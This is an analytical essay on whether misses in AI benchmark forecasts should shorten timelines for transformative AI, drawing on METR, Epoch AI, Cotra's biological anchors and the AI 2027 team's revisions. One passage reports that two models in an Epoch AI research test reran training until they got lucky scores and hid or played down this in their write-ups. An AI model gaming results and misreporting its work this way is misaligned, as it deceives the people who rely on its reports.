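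Most of the questions also had little to do with AI. Only four of the results were for the three language benchmarks and the olympiad. On those four, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. The experts were also far more worried about AI, with a median probability of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. So the more worried group did better on the AI questions. But this comparison has the same problem as the olympiad forecasts, because the two groups differ in many ways and amount to little more than two data points.

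Researchers can also measure skill by asking people to predict each other's answers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers capable of subjective experience, used this method and found weak evidence that better predictors expected the number of such computers to grow faster. Most other beliefs were unrelated to accuracy. In the persuasion tournament, the best predictors of other people's answers gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. People can predict their colleagues' answers well without knowing what will happen, so neither finding should change anyone's view much.

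### Long timelines with fast benchmarks

The argument assumes that people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Some do, but others expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think transformative AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil. Lifland's median for general AI was around 2031 when he commented on their disagreement. Erdil, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median for AI pushing US economic growth above 5% a year at around 2055 to 2060. They disagree mainly about how strongly a rising score indicates that general AI is approaching.

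A beaten forecast hardly affects this dispute. A timeline can be split into two waits, the time until AI saturates today's benchmarks and the time from then until transformative AI. Suppose both forecasters expect the first wait to last two years, but one expects the second to last 4 years and the other 30, so their totals are 6 and 32. If AI then saturates the benchmarks in one year, the totals become 5 and 31. Both forecasters had given the early date the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1.

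The second wait might be long because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench was meant to track the automation of AI research, but its tasks give quick feedback and rarely involve doing several things at once. Research at an AI company involves millions of lines of code. A model could score above the human experts on RE-Bench, as one did in 2025, and still be unable to run a research project.

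Evidence can still count against Erdil's position. Someone who holds it is now predicting economic effects rather than test scores, and should expect AI to be much less useful than its scores suggest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly observed that models become impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. AI revenue in 2025 counts somewhat against his claim about usefulness.

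### Forecasts that would separate the views

A good test question is one on which the two sides give very different probabilities. If one side gives an event probability *a* and the other gives *b*, and the first side is right, the evidence it should expect to gain from the answer, in bits, is

*a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

For the olympiad bet, with *a* = 0.16 and *b* = 0.08, the expected gain is only 0.05 bits. Yudkowsky gained one bit because the less likely outcome occurred, but he would have needed about twenty such bets on independent questions to expect a gain that size. If one side had said 60% and the other 20%, the expected gain would have been 0.55 bits, eleven times as much.

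Such questions are hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

Revenue may help settle the dispute between Lifland and Erdil. The three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $3.4 trillion at the end of 2028, roughly a tenth the size of the US economy. So either growth slows a great deal within a few years, or AI becomes a large part of the economy long before Erdil's median date. The companies' progress in the first half of 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown, but it is still early, and revenue remains far below $3.4 trillion.

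Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now use revenue in their forecasting too, along with "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that METR's time horizons are a poor guide by themselves, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite number would be enough, and people who accept the same measurements disagree about how the trend will change. Their forecasts have since shifted a lot in response to evidence about speed-up. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029, meaning a system that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. After METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027,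 barring a deliberate slowdown.

A third kind of question is whether AI can do particular long and messy jobs. In January 2026 Cotra listed some that she thought AI could probably do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party for twenty guests within a budget, and some that it probably couldn't, such as organising a wedding for a hundred. Someone who expects a long second wait should give both kinds of job lower probabilities than Cotra did, even if they agree with her about every benchmark.

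The drawback is that somebody has to judge the results. Cotra thought that in 2026 AI would probably not write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided the prediction had clearly failed. When she scored it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the answer more ambiguous than she had assumed.

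## Whether the lesson carries over to transformative AI

Someone who brings her date for transformative AI forward because forecasters did badly on MATH is relying on four premises:

1. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too slow.
2. Whatever made them too slow also makes forecasts of transformative AI too slow.
3. When benchmark scores rise, AI also gains the abilities that transformative AI needs.
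4. Nothing else, such as regulation or a shortage of chips, decides the date.

The first premise holds for most forecasts about mathematics and programming, though not for every benchmark or every year. The other three are harder to check because transformative AI hasn't arrived. But even if they are only partly true, she should move her date somewhat.

### A formula for the transfer

Suppose AI reaches benchmark milestones in a fraction *k* of the time forecasters expected. Suppose also that the error carries over to forecasts of transformative AI with a weight *r*, where 0 means not at all and 1 means in full. A forecast of *T* years should then become

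*T* × *k*<sup>*r*</sup>.

For a forecast of 30 years, this gives:

| Time that benchmark milestones took | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expected time (*k* = 0.5) | 30 years | 21 years | 15 years |
| A quarter of it (*k* = 0.25) | 30 years | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| A third longer than expected (*k* = 1.33) | 30 years | 35 years | 40 years |

The famous misses have values of *k* near the one in the second row. The Hypermind crowd's forecasts implied a wait of about 45 months for a score of 50.3% on MATH, and Minerva reached it in about ten, so *k* was 0.22. Superforecasters in 2022 expected to wait 13 years for olympiad gold, which took three, so *k* was 0.23. A fair average over all benchmark forecasts would be higher. The AI Digest respondents, for example, were roughly right about 2025, which puts their *k* near 1. Anyone who uses the formula to correct forecasts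 that were too slow should be willing to use it on forecasts that were too fast, such as *AI 2027*. Its predictions were coming true at about 75% of the expected pace, which fits the last row.

The years are counted from the date of the forecast. A 30-year forecast made in 2021 pointed to 2051. With *k* and *r* both at 0.5, it becomes 2042.

The weight *r* depends not only on the forecasters' habits but also on how much of the forecast is time for AI to gain the necessary abilities. Suppose the 30 years consist of 10 years for that and 20 for everything else, such as building factories and changing laws. If *k* is 0.5 and only the first part shrinks, the total becomes 25 years, which is what the formula gives when *r* is 0.26. If the split is instead 20 and 10, the total becomes 20 years and *r* is 0.58. So two people who make the same mistake about the pace of AI could need different corrections.

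Nobody can measure *r* directly until transformative AI arrives, but some evidence about it is available now. Researchers can examine a timeline for the mistake that threw off the benchmark forecasts. They can also check forecasts of outcomes between benchmark scores and transformative AI, such as employment, AI companies' revenue and the speed of AI research. If those outcomes came early by the same factor as the benchmark scores, *r* is probably close to 1.

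### A timeline that can be taken apart

Most timelines are personal judgements with no calculation shown. The main exception is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who withdrew her time-horizon prediction in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She also allowed for researchers finding more efficient methods over time.

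Nobody knew which comparison with biology was right, so Cotra took a weighted average of several, including one that added up the computation in every animal brain over the whole of evolution. The average gave her a target for training computation. Her starting point was GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, which had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. The forecast date then depended on how quickly she expected the industry to close the gap, and it came out in the 2050s.

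Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits the report with several more years of data. It draws on work by John Crox, who in 2025 compared the inputs of a successor model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. The central quantity is effective compute, the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
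|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Because growth compounds, progress towards the target is measured in logarithms. The gap was closing ln 10.7 / ln 3.6 ≈ 1.85 times as fast as the model assumed, so *k* was about 0.54. Multiplying the whole wait from 2020 to 2053 by *k* moves the forecast to 2038. This estimate is rough because neither rate need hold for decades. Davidson's version of the model also includes AI speeding up its own development, and its forecast moves from 2043 to 2030 with the measured numbers.

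About three-quarters of the shortfall came from the efficiency of methods. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the oldest model's performance had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this figure, partly because large groups of researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark, while nobody could yet do so for transformative AI.

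So Cotra discounted benchmark progress as a guide to transformative AI, which made her estimate worse. On these numbers, the discount accounts for about a quarter of the shortfall and the paper itself for about half. Later research showed that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

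This is good evidence for the second premise. The 2021 crowd also underestimated the effect of better methods, which accounted for most of Minerva's gain on MATH. Two quite different forecasts, made about a year apart, were therefore too low for much the same reason.

The audit shows that an input to Cotra's model was wrong, but it doesn't show that her date was wrong, because 2030 is only the output of the corrected model. If transformative AI needs far more computation than Cotra's average, the two errors could partly cancel. Many people with long timelines also never used a model like hers. They may expect delays from robotics or institutions, and her mistake about algorithms is irrelevant to those delays.

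Cotra's report was overconfident as well as biased. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Astral Codex Ten now describes as the middle of the discussion. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra should have used ranges for the growth rates instead of single values. Ranges would have given early dates a higher probability, even with a poor central estimate of algorithmic progress.

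Some critics suspect that the inputs ended up supporting a date in the 2050s because that date sounded respectable. Timelines chosen this way could be too long even when every input looks reasonable. I see no need for this explanation in Cotra's case, because she had few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from, but it is hard to rule out for forecasters who show less of their working.

### Forecasts over several decades

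Short-range errors might also carry over because people who forecast badly over one year might forecast badly over thirty. There is little research on this. For *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. Most were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. He concluded that we know very little about how accurate such forecasts are.

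Tetlock and colleagues (2023) used better data in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead, on whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

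That suggests that short-range results contain some information about long-range ones. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose quantities that rarely change, so anyone who predicted little change had a good chance of being right. AI, by contrast, has changed often. Their results are a modest reason to think *r* is above zero, but they hardly help in choosing between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Test scores and useful work

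The third premise would fail if AI could keep getting better at tests without getting much better at work. The best-known evidence for that is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), an experiment with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

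The developers expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their working time by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their working time by 19%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspects that the tools take much longer to learn than people assume. Models already had impressive scores on programming benchmarks, so the experiment is a reason for caution about treating either benchmark scores or users' impressions as evidence that AI speeds up work.

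A follow-up by METR (2026) using late-2025 tools did not repeat the result. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it.

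Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Speed rises more than value partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when the programmers in the experiment were working more slowly with AI but believing they were faster. METR's staff, who know the experiment's result well, reported smaller gains than any other group.

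There is a similar gap in office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them were the top models on its Capabilities Index. Someone who forecast index scores perfectly could still have been too optimistic about how well the models would do this work.

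Revenue is the strongest evidence on the other side, because customers who get nothing from a product tend to stop paying for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. He argues that these figures are more likely to understate AI's value than to exaggerate it, because competition from free models holds prices down.

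Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows any faster. Todd regards it as an open question whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total. Still, forecasters with short timelines had underestimated revenue, so the error did carry over from scores to revenue, which is a step between scores and a changed society.

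The lesson has not yet carried over to employment or economic output, where most forecasters expected little change and were right. I don't think this counts heavily against the third premise. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of the American economy. At that size, even very useful AI could be hard to see in national statistics. If revenue keeps growing as fast as it has and the statistics still haven't moved by 2028, the objection will be much stronger.

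### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is the kind of work that matters most for timelines, because a gain there could bring every later gain forward, in which case *r* could exceed 1. If research runs 1.7 times as fast, progress that would have taken ten years takes under six, and less if the speed-up keeps growing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct look at whether this has begun. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the pace of progress had doubled, the result that so surprised the *AI 2027* team.

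That figure is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is more confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the effect applies only to the current pace, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

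AI's estimated contribution depends heavily on the starting figure for the overall speed-up. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, a doubled pace implies a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7 due to AI. A pace 1.4 times the earlier one implies a factor of about 1.3, and a pace 1.1 times the earlier one implies less than 1.1. A factor of 1.7 would be a historic change in how research works, while a factor below 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

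In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't settle whether they did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it.

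A small experiment gives independent support for a recent speed-up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the result may not extend to other research, much of which is harder to measure than a script's running time.

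Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test closer to a whole research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

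GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by luck, and they hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

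Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a known idea, not just coming up with one.

The two findings are compatible. A company can work much faster with AI that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the questions and check the answers. Owen and Bye tested AI without people in those roles. Their test covers only one invention, and they say models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The METR assessment is a reason to expect faster progress now, but the Epoch AI test is a reason to doubt that the speed-up will grow without limit before models get better at research judgement.

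### What else could decide the date

Ignoring other obstacles is more defensible than it may look. Computing power was the most obvious likely bottleneck, but Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices turned out nearly right, so a shortage hasn't held the industry back so far. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

But the fourth premise also depends on what counts as arrival. Under the LEAP panel's definition, general AI arrives once a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. If a company kept such a system for its own use, general AI would arrive later under this definition, even though AI's abilities had not been delayed. Laws, factories and customers can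 also delay transformative AI.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey soon after the release of GPT-5 and found that people disagree far more about these later steps than about the pace of AI. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI could outdo people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap closed.

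The survey also asked about drastic changes to society, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. Experts gave each a median probability of more than 18%, and superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. The experts tended to think such an acceleration would mean general AI and rapid upheaval, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way.

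The exact medians mean little with so few participants, but the pattern is still useful for choosing *r*. A superforecaster of this kind could accept that she was badly wrong about MATH, that AI research is speeding up and that her past errors share a cause, and still hardly move her date for a transformed society, because beaten benchmark forecasts aren't evidence that she is wrong about power stations. The survey also suggests which results would change people's minds about the pace. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, which has day-long tasks, because many already expected it.

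### How far forecasters moved their dates

People have been revising their timelines throughout this period, and the formula gives a way to judge the size of those revisions. AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when they expected High-Level Machine Intelligence, meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task. The median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in a year that included the release of ChatGPT.

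Counted from 2022, the expected wait fell from 38 years to 25, or 66% of its previous length. If benchmark milestones were arriving in half the expected time (*k* = 0.5), the researchers acted as though *r* were 0.6. If *k* was 0.25, they acted as though *r* were 0.3. Either correction is defensible, but I doubt that many of them reasoned this way, because their dates depended so heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, a milestone that sounds almost the same, the median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than 2047, a gap over five times as large as the 13-year shift.

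In spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast when most of its members will agree that general AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the experts' conditional forecast (0.5 / 0.8). That is around 2057 or 2058 if we draw a straight line between their median and their 75th percentile of 2065.

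The same experts give a 25% conditional chance of 2039 or earlier, or about 20% without the condition, so they are not dismissing short timelines. But their answers are hard to reconcile with how soon AI reached some of the panel's benchmark forecasts. The experts may think AI will take far longer to cover every occupation than any test suggests, which Hong's results make reasonable. They may also have corrected their forecasts too little. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because LEAP had not asked for this date before that spring.

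The team behind *AI 2027* has moved much further, and in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Whose | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | General AI | 2027 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | General AI | End of 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | The team | AI that codes autonomously | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
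| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The team | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only some rows are directly comparable. At the start of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the later dates, which put superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo explained then that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario.

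The slow pace alone didn't justify so large a delay. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They forecast later dates because they also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Evidence from 2026 soon went against their overall forecast, and in April of that year AI Futures Project reported that both had moved their dates for automated coding earlier by more than a year.

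The November revision, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, is the most dramatic. Besides the new date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. METR's assessment of Anthropic was their biggest reason.

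They supported the new date with several methods, most of which gave 2027. One extrapolated the recent growth in AI's research judgement, and another extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. A third used employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on information from one company, and staff there may overrate AI's help, as the programmers did in 2025.

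Another method took the team's existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But the model had assigned such a speed-up a very low probability. The method uses the surprise to update the forecast about AI while assuming the model is right, yet a result that unlikely is also evidence that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues recognise this, and they looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion.

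How far someone should follow them depends on how much she trusts METR's figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 a 65% chance if the speed-up is as large as METR estimates, and a 20% chance if it is mostly a quirk of measurement. If she is 60% confident in the estimate, her overall chance is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 20% = 47%. If she is 80% confident, it is 56%. METR's range is wide enough that either level of confidence seems reasonable, so a date in 2027 is a serious possibility but not the only sensible forecast.

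Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is near the lower figure, at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the revisions are in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He also complains that many of the revisions are late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal pace for months and a careful reader should have updated already. If he is right, a large jump in November reflects how those forecasters had been handling earlier evidence more than METR's report.

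Two people from the earlier debates have also changed their views. Christiano, who in 2022 thought transformative AI by 2040 unlikely, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Patel, who had doubted how useful the models were, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The LEAP panel's published dates are from May, six months before METR's assessment, so we can't tell from them whether its members would react the same way.
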